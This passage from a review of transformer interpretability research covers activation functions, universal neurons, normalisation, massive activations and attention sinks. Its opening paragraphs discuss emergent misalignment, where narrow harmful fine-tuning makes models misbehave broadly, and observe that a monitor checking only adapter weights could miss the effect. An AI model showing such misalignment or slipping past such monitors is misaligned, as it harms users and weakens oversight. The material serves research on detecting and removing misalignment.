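The strongest evidence that a vector can be reused unchanged comes from models that share a pretraining run. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Researchers have found similar directions for this behaviour in separately fine-tuned models. In one experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a single direction at every layer reduced the share of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 per cent.

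The fine-tuning in that experiment changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model. Removing the direction from the adapter's output alone reduced misalignment only to 13 per cent. The adapter therefore seems to cause misalignment mostly by making later parts of the model produce the direction. A monitor that checked only the adapter's weights for this direction could miss much of the effect.

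Fine-tuned versions of the same model can also share the components involved in a behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by how much they contribute to emergent misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every version, and activations from these heads in one version could partly replace those in another.

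*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that the fine-tuned models have independent data and training set-ups but share a base model. They all inherited that model's heads and coordinates, so their agreement is less surprising than it would be between models from separate pretraining runs, where heads with the same index need not correspond. The evidence supports trying one misalignment direction on many fine-tuned versions of the same model, but it gives no reason to expect that direction to work unchanged after a new pretraining run. A developer would then need to map the direction into the new model or fit a new one, and test the result in either case.

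## Individual neurons and the choice of activation function

Nothing in the architecture fixes the residual stream's axes, so a direction found in one model often has to be rotated before it works in another. In a feed-forward block, however, the activation function acts on each neuron separately. This singles out one set of axes, so it makes sense to ask what a particular neuron does. The choice of activation function may affect how to describe a neuron and how often it recurs in a model trained from another seed.

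### Why a nonlinearity gives a layer preferred axes

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that squeeze a list of features $x$ into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct it. If the hidden layer is linear, it holds $Wx$, and the network multiplies this by $W^\top$ to get the features back. As with the residual stream, a rotation $Q$ of this layer leaves the output unchanged, because

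$$(QW)^\top(QW)=W^\top Q^\top QW=W^\top W$$

Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer breaks this symmetry:

$$h=\text{ReLU}(Wx),\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Because ReLU's effect depends on the axes, training can favor features that line up with individual neurons.

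Features don't always get their own neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with ten features and five neurons and varied how often each feature was present. When features were present in at least half of the inputs, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were present in 20 to 50 per cent, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the other two. Below about 4 per cent, every feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. Storing more features than there are neurons is called superposition, and it makes single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

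These patterns come from the best of 1,000 networks per setting, although typical networks were often similar. The task is also artificial, since the hidden ReLU only makes it harder. But Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift from single-feature to mixed neurons when the network had to compute absolute values, which it can't do without the ReLU. An activation function therefore makes single neurons possible units of analysis, but rare features, which include most features of language, can still be spread over several neurons.

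### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues measured how many neurons recur in practice. They ran five copies of GPT-2 Medium, trained from different seeds, on 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one copy with those of every neuron in the other four. A high correlation could arise simply because there are so many candidates, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other copies. The score of neuron $i$ is its excess correlation:

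$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}-\max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron in copy $m$, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture. If a neuron's best partners correlate with it at 0.75 on average and the best mixtures at 0.2, its score is 0.55. Subtracting $\bar\rho$ tests whether the neuron axes are special, because mixing preserves most of the layer's information and removes only the special role of single neurons.

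Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3 per cent) did. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small. They concluded that single neurons are not the right unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour.

The few universal neurons are usually easy to interpret. The most common kind, found mainly in the first two layers, responds to one word or part of a word. Alphabet neurons respond to a letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. 18 of the 26 letters have one. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, to a position in the text, to grammatical properties such as plurals, or to topics and places such as Canada or Japan. Universal neurons are mostly inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing.

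Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their output weights. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, and suppression neurons lower them. A few other neurons switch attention heads off or adjust the model's confidence. In all five copies, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and suppression neurons predominated at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. This pattern is a better basis for claims about a class of models than any single neuron, because checking it doesn't require matching neurons between copies.

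*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. The table gives the share of neurons that count as universal under three thresholds.

| Threshold for excess correlation | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The number of universal neurons depends far more on the choice of threshold than on the time of measurement, and moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly halves or doubles the count. Most universal neurons had already formed by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, so the study can't show how much earlier they formed. Over 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was over 90 per cent in the last two layers and lower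 in layers 3 to 5.

When Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially, and the neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Removing non-universal neurons changed little. They write that they removed all of these, which would be about 94 per cent of the model's neurons. A language model is unlikely to work after losing that many, and they also call these neurons a control, so they may have removed a smaller group. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, so a fair control would match both the number of neurons and the size of their weights. The result supports the claim that universal neurons matter, but it doesn't show that the other neurons are unimportant.

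### A gated neuron has two inputs

GPT-2 and Pythia both use GELU. Most recent language models use a gated function instead, usually SwiGLU, which is built from a function called SiLU:

$$\text{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad a_{\text{SwiGLU}}(x)=\text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. GELU and SiLU look much alike. Both are close to $z$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, with a shallow dip in between that reaches −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU. A GELU neuron can therefore be strongly positive but never strongly negative. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies the gate by a second reading of the same vector, which can have any size and either sign:

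| Gate input | SiLU of the gate | Second input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −3 | 0.81 |

The neuron adds its activation times its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. In the first row it adds 5.28 times this vector, and in the second it subtracts the same amount, although the gate detects the same thing in both. "This neuron fires for medical text" is a reasonable description of a GELU neuron, but a description of a gated neuron has to state what opens the gate, what determines the sign of the activation, and what the neuron writes for each sign.

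Ignoring the sign of an activation leads to large errors. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) identified the components that carry individual predictions, both feed-forward neurons and single attention-head channels. None of these components had a negative activation in GPT-2, but 47 per cent did in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 48 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Oskin then amplified single components to test whether the tokens favoured by their output weights became more likely. For components with negative activations, this succeeded only 4 to 11 per cent of the time, because amplifying them makes those tokens less likely. Taking the sign into account raised the success rate across all components to 96 to 97 per cent.

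The sign of a gated neuron's activation is also partly arbitrary. Reversing both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged, so two copies of a model can contain the same neuron with opposite activations. Their correlation would be −1, and a search for the highest positive correlation would miss the match. A count of universal neurons in gated models would therefore have to use the absolute value of the correlation. The published estimates that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons are universal come from GELU models, where this problem doesn't arise, and may not hold for gated ones.

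### What gated neurons do across models

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the direction each neuron reads from ($w_{\text{in}}$) with the direction it writes to ($w_{\text{out}}$). They used only the weights of 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. When its gate is open, a neuron strengthens the component it detects along $w_{\text{in}}$ if the two vectors point in similar directions, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. Gerstner and Schütze call these effects enrichment and depletion.

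In all 12 models, enrichment dominated the early-middle layers and the last few layers shifted towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote to a direction they also read, by a cosine threshold of 0.5, and about half did in layers 7 to 11. Over 80 per cent of these were conditional enrichment neurons, whose gate reads a direction at right angles to the one they strengthen. One such neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well" when both readings suggest that "well" comes next, as after "Oh,".

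The older models look different. In GPT-2, neurons with opposed input and output weights are mostly in the early layers, and a study of OPT, which uses ReLU, found early neurons that detect a token and then suppress it. Gerstner and Schütze infer that gated models have a quite different structure. The contrast is suggestive, but GPT-2 and OPT also differ from the newer models in training data and other design choices. The OPT study also classified neurons by their activations instead of their weights. The agreement among 12 gated models from several developers is stronger evidence than the contrast with two older ones.

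Weights alone can also mislead, because a slightly negative gate input reverses a neuron's effect. One OLMo-7B neuron appears from its weights to remove the prediction "again". But when "again" is only weakly expected, the gate input is slightly negative and the neuron reinforces the prediction instead.

This reversal affects whole layers. The outputs of consecutive layers in a language model tend to partly cancel, and earlier researchers suggested that each layer filters out some of what the previous one wrote. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) trace much of the effect in gated models to closed gates, which make up 62 to 83 per cent of the gates at a typical token. With a gate input of −1, a neuron that reads 3 along some direction writes −0.81 back along it if its input and output weights are equal. Across thousands of neurons, these contributions add up and weaken almost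 anything the previous layer wrote, whether or not it was useful.

To test this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually setting the negative side of its activation function to zero. The average cosine between consecutive layers' contributions rose from −0.18 to 0.02, but stayed at −0.17 in a control that kept the negative side. The altered model predicted text less well, but other controls made equally worse by different means still showed the cancellation. In small models trained from scratch, removing the negative side eliminated the cancellation in three of four runs with matched performance.

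GPT-2 and Pythia-160M also weaken the previous layer's output, but through active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. The same effect can therefore depend on different kinds of neurons under different activation functions, and the kind responsible in GPT-2 is the wrong kind to look for in Llama.

### Five functions on modular addition

Experiments on small networks can isolate the effect of the activation function, which comparisons of whole model families can't. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons to add modulo 97, changing only the activation function, with three seeds per function.

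As in the Clock and related solutions, most neurons have weights that are waves. A neuron of frequency $f$, with $k=2\pi f/97$, receives a wave in $a$ with phase $\phi_a$ and a wave in $b$ with phase $\phi_b$, and its output weights form a wave over the candidate answers with phase $\phi_{\text{out}}$. A quadratic activation shows how the phases have to fit together. Squaring the sum of the two input waves gives, among other terms,

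$$2\cos(ka-\phi_a)\cos(kb-\phi_b)=\cos\!\big(k(a+b)-(\phi_a+\phi_b)\big)+\cos\!\big(k(a-b)-(\phi_a-\phi_b)\big)$$

The first term on the right is a wave in $a+b$. The neuron favours the correct answer only if its output wave is in phase with this term, which requires $\phi_{\text{out}}=\phi_a+\phi_b$. The table shows how closely trained networks satisfied this relation.

| Activation | Neurons with wave-like weights (of 256) | Correlation of $\phi_{\text{out}}$ with $\phi_a+\phi_b$ |
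|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 233 | 0.999 |
| GELU | 228 | 1.000 |
| SiLU | 242 | 0.999 |
| Quadratic | 151 | 0.940 |
| Tanh | 251 | 0.048 |

Nearly half of the neurons in the quadratic networks had input weights of almost zero, and once Swaroop excluded these, the correlation exceeded 0.999 there too. The shape of the waves was less stable than their phases. With ReLU, the input weights were nearly square waves, which switch between two values. Swaroop found these in 15 separate seeds, but none of the other four activation functions produced them.

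Tanh networks learned the task almost perfectly, but the relation seems to fail in them. Much of this apparent failure comes from a symmetry. Since $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, reversing the sign of all of a neuron's weights, including its bias, leaves its contribution unchanged but shifts each of the three waves by half a turn. The sum $\phi_a+\phi_b$ then shifts by a full turn, which makes no difference, while $\phi_{\text{out}}$ shifts by only half a turn. So every tanh neuron that satisfies the relation has an equivalent version that misses it by half a turn, and training can produce either. When Swaroop treated phases half a turn apart as equal, the correlation was 0.967.

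That is still weaker than for the other functions, and a further test suggests a real difference. Swaroop replaced the trained weights with ideal waves, keeping only the frequencies and phases. Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent for the other four functions but fell to 0.8 per cent for tanh, which is about chance. The replacement also set all biases to zero, which probably explains the failure. Without a bias, shifting both input waves by half a cycle reverses a tanh neuron's output but leaves the wave in $a+b$ unchanged, so the neuron's contributions to the right answer cancel on average. Tanh networks seem to need biases, unlike the others. Swaroop leaves the algorithm used by tanh networks to future work.

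The agreement among four activation functions is good evidence that the phase relation doesn't depend on the details of the nonlinearity. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the task almost completely determines the relation. The test also used SiLU without a second input, so it included no gated neurons.

### Controlled comparisons in language models

Researchers have tested the activation function less than the seed, normalisation or tokeniser, the other three training and architecture choices that might change an interpretability finding. Oskin's study is the main controlled comparison of internal mechanisms across activation functions. He trained models the size of GPT-2 Small with GELU, ReLU, sigmoid and softplus. The last two always increase with their input; sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, and softplus is a smooth version of ReLU.

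Oskin first asked whether a neuron's input weights reveal which tokens activate it. For the eight strongest tokens, the weights of GELU neurons agreed with measured activations 59 per cent of the time, after correcting for chance. For the top 256, agreement fell slightly below chance. For sigmoid and softplus neurons, it was around 80 per cent throughout. Oskin attributes the difference to the dip in GELU, whose output falls as its input rises towards −0.75. An input of −2 gives an activation of −0.05 and an input of −1 gives −0.16, so a better match with the weights lowers the activation. About 60 per cent of all inputs to the GELU neurons were below −0.75.

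He also measured how many components a prediction depends on, in three ways. The table gives medians.

| Activation | Components that supply 90% of the prediction | Including everything they depend on | Smallest set that reproduces the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 53 | 736 | 8 |
| Sigmoid | 34 | 99 | 12 |
| Softplus | 36 | 123 | 10 |
| ReLU | 32 | 182 | 13 |

GELU has the largest circuits by the first two measures and the smallest by the third. The first measure also varied between seeds, from 45 to 107 components with GELU and from 9 to 44 with sigmoid. Researchers who claim that one activation function gives simpler circuits therefore need to specify their definition of a circuit.

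The comparison with GELU is confounded because the other three models also pass the value vectors of their attention heads through a sigmoid. Oskin tested the result on input weights more cleanly. He kept a trained GELU model's weights and inputs fixed and changed only the function he applied to those inputs before ranking the tokens. Agreement for the top eight rose from 67 per cent with GELU to at least 96 per cent with softplus or sigmoid. There is no equally clean test for the circuit sizes. The ReLU models also predicted text about 10 per cent worse than the others, and lower quality can make a model look more interpretable. Oskin found that models whose training had failed looked easier to interpret than successful ones.

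Comparing existing models would not have revealed these differences reliably. The number of upstream components that feed a typical component was consistently related to the activation function in Oskin's matched models, but not in 12 models from other developers. However, OPT, the only ReLU model among the 12, had by far the least cancellation between components, as did Oskin's own ReLU model.

Other controlled comparisons mostly measure performance. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares pairs of small models that differ in their gate function, with three seeds at each of two sizes. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU, an ungated function used in the Nemotron-3 architecture, and reports up to 1 per cent lower training loss with SwiGLU. Neither comparison shows whether the models use the same mechanisms.

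An older experiment suggests that performance is a poor guide to internal differences between models with different activation functions. SoLU, which multiplies each input by its softmax over the layer, was designed to make neurons respond to one feature each, and according to *Neuron to Graph* (2023), SoLU models have more such neurons. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another through a learned linear map. Joining a GELU model to a SoLU model reduced performance more than joining two identical GELU models, whichever model supplied the early layers. The two kinds of model scored almost the same on ordinary benchmarks.

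## Normalisation placement, massive activations and attention sinks

In the middle layers of nearly all modern language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, but only on a few tokens. These values are called massive activations. Many attention heads in these models also send much of their attention to a single token that carries little information, often the first one in the text, which is known as an attention sink. Both usually involve the same tokens, which is a reason to treat them as one mechanism, but recent experiments with different kinds of normalisation suggest that the link between them is partly a product of how most models normalise their activations.

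Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common sinks are. They counted a head as a sink head if, on average, more than 0.3 of its attention went to the first token of a 64-token text. In GPT-2 XL, 77 per cent of heads were sink heads, and in Llama 3 8B, 99 per cent were. The share in Llama 3 8B was still 91 per cent on random tokens, so the sink hardly depends on meaning.

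A head's attention weights have to sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place to put the unneeded weight because every later token can attend to it.

### How a spike becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the mechanism in pre-norm models from the Llama and Qwen families. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer creates the massive activation, or spike. For the tokens that spike, the SiLU function in this SwiGLU block leaves the gate reading almost unchanged, and the most important neurons take both of the readings they multiply along nearly the same direction $s$. The block therefore adds approximately

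$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

to coordinate $k$, where $\tilde h$ is the normalised input. Doubling the input's component along $s$ quadruples the output. Only a few coordinates have a very large $\lambda_k$, and they share almost the same $s$, so they spike together.

The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns almost any token towards $s$. When Sun and colleagues put each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens in first position, 31,887 spiked. Full stops and line breaks can spike elsewhere because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

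The residual stream then carries the spike through the network. Later blocks add values that are two to three orders of magnitude smaller, until a feed-forward block near the end adds a value of opposite sign and cancels the spike. In between, every block receives a normalised copy of the stream. With all gains at 1, RMSNorm turns two spike tokens with different contents into nearly the same vector:

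$$\begin{aligned}(1000,\;1,\;2,\;3)&\;\to\;(2.000,\;0.002,\;0.004,\;0.006)\\(1000,\,-3,\;0,\;1)&\;\to\;(2.000,\,-0.006,\;0.000,\;0.002)\end{aligned}$$

If the first coordinate were 1 instead of 1000, the results would be (0.52, 0.52, 1.03, 1.55) and (0.60, −1.81, 0, 0.60), which are easy to tell apart. The spike makes the root mean square so large that dividing by it shrinks the token's other coordinates almost to zero.

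An attention head computes its keys from the normalised vector, so all spike tokens get nearly the same key, whatever the prompt. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the other keys, and these heads attend to the spike token by default. Gu and colleagues found in several model families that sink tokens have unusually short value vectors, so attending to them has little effect on the output.

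### Changing the normalisation

To find out which of these steps are necessary, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. They report a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) amount to 10 billion. Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average.

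| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, with only queries and keys normalised at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

For vectors of 4,096 entries, the second normalisation in sandwich norm limits each entry of a block's output to $\sqrt{4096}=64$ before the learned gains are applied, so one block cannot easily add a value in the thousands. The largest activation fell by 86 per cent and the sink ratio barely changed.

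DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a bounded function that acts on each coordinate separately. A plain tanh turns the two example vectors into (1, 0.76, 0.96, 1.00) and (1, −1.00, 0, 0.76). The large first entry no longer shrinks the others, so a spike can't turn different tokens into the same vector. The DynamicTanh model had small activations and the highest sink ratio of the four models. It still used the first token as a default attention target, but Sun and colleagues did not determine how.

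They report one number per setting, with no repeat runs from other seeds and no error bars, so the difference between 46.0 and 44.7 per cent is not evidence of an effect on its own. The drop in the largest activation is more convincing, because all three alternatives to pre-norm are far below the range of 1,447 to 3,818 that they found when they varied only the learning rate of the pre-norm model. Across the same learning rates, the sink ratio ranged from 18.6 to 51.5 per cent, so the higher ratio with DynamicTanh could be due to something other than the normalisation.

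Kim and colleagues trained models with each placement from five seeds and compared their performance. At 3.2 billion parameters, the average benchmark score was 58.6 for sandwich norm, 56.7 for pre-norm and 46.5 for post-norm. This supports the view that a model can do without pre-norm without performing worse, but it doesn't show how much sinks or spikes vary between seeds.

### Other changes to the model

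Sun and colleagues also varied the feed-forward block, weight decay, attention and the positions used for training. All the models in the next table use pre-norm.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SwiGLU, weight decay 0.1) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU instead of SwiGLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Attention layers instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
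| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current activations | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The SwiGLU mechanism explains how Llama 2 7B creates its spikes, but other blocks can create them too. A model with no feed-forward blocks still produced a spike of 637, which built up over several layers.

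The higher sink ratio with GELU may not be a general effect. Gu and colleagues made the same comparison in models with about 60 million parameters and got the opposite order, with 14.8 per cent for GELU and 18.2 per cent for SwiGLU. The two experiments differ in model size and data, and each gives a single value per setting. In both, sinks appeared under every activation function tested.

Both sinks and spikes nearly disappeared when heads had a gate that depends on the current activations. Such a gate can reduce a head's output when that output would not be useful, which makes a sink less necessary. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating also weakens both in Pythia-410M. A gate with a fixed setting had little effect on sinks, which supports the idea that sinks serve to switch heads off for particular inputs.

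The last row seems to show the reverse of the sandwich norm result, with enormous spikes and few sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts. However, they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and this model had learned to predict only from position 1,024 onwards. It may have sinks in the longer texts it was trained on, so the evidence for spikes without sinks is weaker than the evidence for sinks without spikes.

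### Why a larger sample of models would not have helped

Massive activations and attention sinks do occur together, as earlier work observed. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama 2 7B the size of the first token's vector jumps at the same layer where the sink appears, and calls this jump a critical precursor. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* traces sinks to massive activations in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters.

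Finding attention sinks and activation spikes together in many models is weak evidence that the two are necessarily linked if those models share the design choice that makes them occur together. Adding more pre-norm models from more developers would make the correlation look stronger without testing what happens under another kind of normalisation. Sun and colleagues could separate sinks from spikes because they changed the normalisation and kept the rest of the recipe fixed.

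Their result does not rule out that spikes support sinks in a particular pre-norm model. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested this in a partly trained Pythia-410M. Removing any one of the three most important spike coordinates lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. Removing random coordinates had almost no effect. Spikes can help maintain the sink in this model even if transformers don't need spikes to form sinks.

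### Why training produces both

The requirement that attention weights sum to one seems to be a major cause of sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid that scores each token independently, and the share of sink heads fell from 18.2 to 0.4 per cent. When they made the sigmoid scores sum to one, the share rose to 30.2 per cent. In models with 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid without this constraint lowered the share from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent and prevented massive activations.

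Giving each head an artificial target can also remove the sink from the first token. Gu and colleagues added a learned key with a value vector of zero, and the sink moved to it completely. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes a pretrained model with a similar learned target. In the layers where tokens can attend only to nearby tokens, the heads put 48 per cent of their attention on this target and 0.3 per cent on the first token.

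Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose an explanation for why pre-norm models with sinks also develop spikes. Training adjusts a model with gradients, which flow backwards through the network, and attention weights pass them back to the tokens that received attention. If $a_{ts}$ is the attention from token $t$ to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient for the value vector of token $s$ is

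$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t$$

Suppose that in a text of 64 tokens, the first token attends only to itself and each of the other 63 places half of its attention on the first. If all the $g_t$ are equal, the first token receives 1 + 63/2 = 32.5 times the gradient of a single token. In trained models, Chen and colleagues typically measured gradients at the first token 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

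RMSNorm can weaken this gradient before it reaches earlier layers, because the most it can pass back is proportional to $1/\text{rms}(x)$, where rms is the root mean square of the token's vector. A single spike of 3,818 gives a vector of 4,096 entries a root mean square of about 60, so the maximum is about a sixtieth of what it would be with a root mean square of 1. On this account, the sink comes first and the spike develops because it keeps training stable.

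To test the idea, Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients that flow back through short value vectors, such as those of sink tokens. One version of this change left the forward computation unchanged. As predicted, the massive activations shrank while the sinks largely remained. The idea also fits the results for gates and sigmoid attention, where removing the sinks removed the massive activations. The model trained only on later positions would be a counterexample if it really had few sinks, so it would be useful to measure its sinks on long texts.

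Weight decay tends to produce smaller spikes and more sinks. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size of the spikes was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, so four times as much weight decay roughly halves the peak. This agrees in direction with the jump to 12,275 when Sun and colleagues turned weight decay off. In the models that Gu and colleagues trained, the share of sink heads was 15 per cent without weight decay and 41 per cent at a strength of 0.5, and it collapsed only at strengths that damaged the model. Weight decay also made attention heads more stable across seeds.

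### What changes with the seed

McClendon and colleagues provide some of the seed comparisons that the 7B experiments lack. They identified the three largest spike coordinates in three copies of Pythia-410M:

| Copy | Largest spike coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default seed | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

No coordinate appears twice, as one would expect if each copy's three were drawn at random from the 1,024 available. The number of spike coordinates, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink token also varied between seeds. Within the default run, the three final spike coordinates were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. A tool that suppresses coordinate 357 to control the sink would therefore work on one copy at best, but one that finds the largest coordinates on the sink token could be applied to all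 three.

Sinks can also distort the cosine similarity that Bali and colleagues used to match heads across seeds. Suppose two heads each give 0.8 of their attention to the first token and the remaining 0.2 to one other token, which is different for each head. The cosine similarity of their attention is 0.64/0.68, or 0.94, even though they share only the first token. In models with many sink heads, such comparisons would be worth repeating without the first token.

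### How pre-norm limits the separation of information

Pre-norm may also affect ordinary tokens. Many known circuits need a head to read one kind of information and ignore the rest, as when a head finds the previous token from its position alone. In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) point out that pre-norm makes this difficult because it divides the whole vector by a single number.

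Suppose a vector stores a token's position in one subspace and its identity in another, at right angles to the first. The position part has length 12. If the identity part has length 9, the whole vector has length 15, and dividing by this length leaves a position part of 12/15 = 0.8. If another token in the same position has an identity part of length 16, the whole vector has length 20 and the position part becomes 12/20 = 0.6, so a head that reads only position gets a different signal for the two tokens.

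Menary and colleagues prove that a pre-norm model can avoid this interference only if each kind of information has a constant length and all the subspaces are at right angles. They call this structure "orthogonal spheres". The alternative they studied, QKV-norm, normalises the queries, keys and values after the head reads them from the stream. The subspaces then only have to be linearly independent.

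Interference can make a head attend to the wrong token. If the correct token scores 10 and another scores 9, shortening the correct token's key by 6 per cent and lengthening the other's by 6 per cent changes the scores to 9.40 and 9.54. Menary and colleagues call this switch "circuit collapse". Changing only the query's length can't cause it, because that multiplies both scores by the same factor.

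Menary and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained to do addition. In the main pre-norm model, 90 per cent of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within 20 per cent of the median, and the spread was wider with QKV-norm. This fits the prediction, although the difference was smaller in one of two variations of the models. The measurement left out the token that starts each sequence, where one would expect a massive activation. When they added random noise to the lengths of queries and keys at a level of 11 per cent, 1 per cent of sharply focused attention patterns collapsed.

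The noise was artificial, and Menary and colleagues say they did not observe interference between subspaces directly. The less restrictive design, QKV-norm, did worse than pre-norm on problems more complex than those used in training, getting 46.8 per cent of tokens right compared with 66.7 per cent. The theory gives a good reason to include normalisation when analysing a circuit, but it doesn't show that interference causes many errors in practice.

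### Pre-norm and post-norm compared directly

Most language models use pre-norm because it makes training more stable. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) showed that post-norm models start with large gradients near the output, so they need a low learning rate at the start of training. Few studies compare the internal mechanisms of the two designs.

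Gu and colleagues trained a small pre-norm model and a small post-norm model. Sink heads made up 18.2 per cent of the pre-norm model's heads and 13.5 per cent of the post-norm model's. Changing the learning rate had a much larger effect, moving the pre-norm figure between 3 and 32 per cent. The post-norm model also had massive activations, but only immediately before each normalisation, which removed them. A researcher who looked only at the vectors passed from layer to layer would miss them.

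Post-norm also changes how long information lasts in the stream. If a block's output is as large as the stream and unrelated to it, normalising their sum multiplies the older content by $1/\sqrt2$. After 12 such blocks, the original content has shrunk to 1/64 of its size, whereas under pre-norm it keeps its full size. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) found that in six-layer translation models, a layer's output depended more on that layer's own contribution under post-norm than under pre-norm. A method that attributes a prediction to individual layers may therefore give late layers more weight in a post-norm model than in a pre-norm model, even if the two perform the task equally well.

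The learned parameters of normalisation layers can have opposite roles in pre-norm and post-norm models. Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, removed these parameters from 13 language and vision models. The pre-norm models then memorised more and learned less reliably, while the post-norm models memorised less and recovered the genuine labels of examples. GPT-2 is pre-norm, so findings about what its normalisation layers do may not hold for post-norm models.

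## Removing layer normalisation from GPT-2

Most comparisons of normalisation use separately trained models, so all the weights differ. A narrower test is to remove the normalisation layers from one trained model and run the same interpretability tools before and after. Researchers have done this for all four sizes of GPT-2. One tool became exact, another did not improve, and a well-documented group of neurons stopped having any effect.

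### How normalisation obstructs analysis

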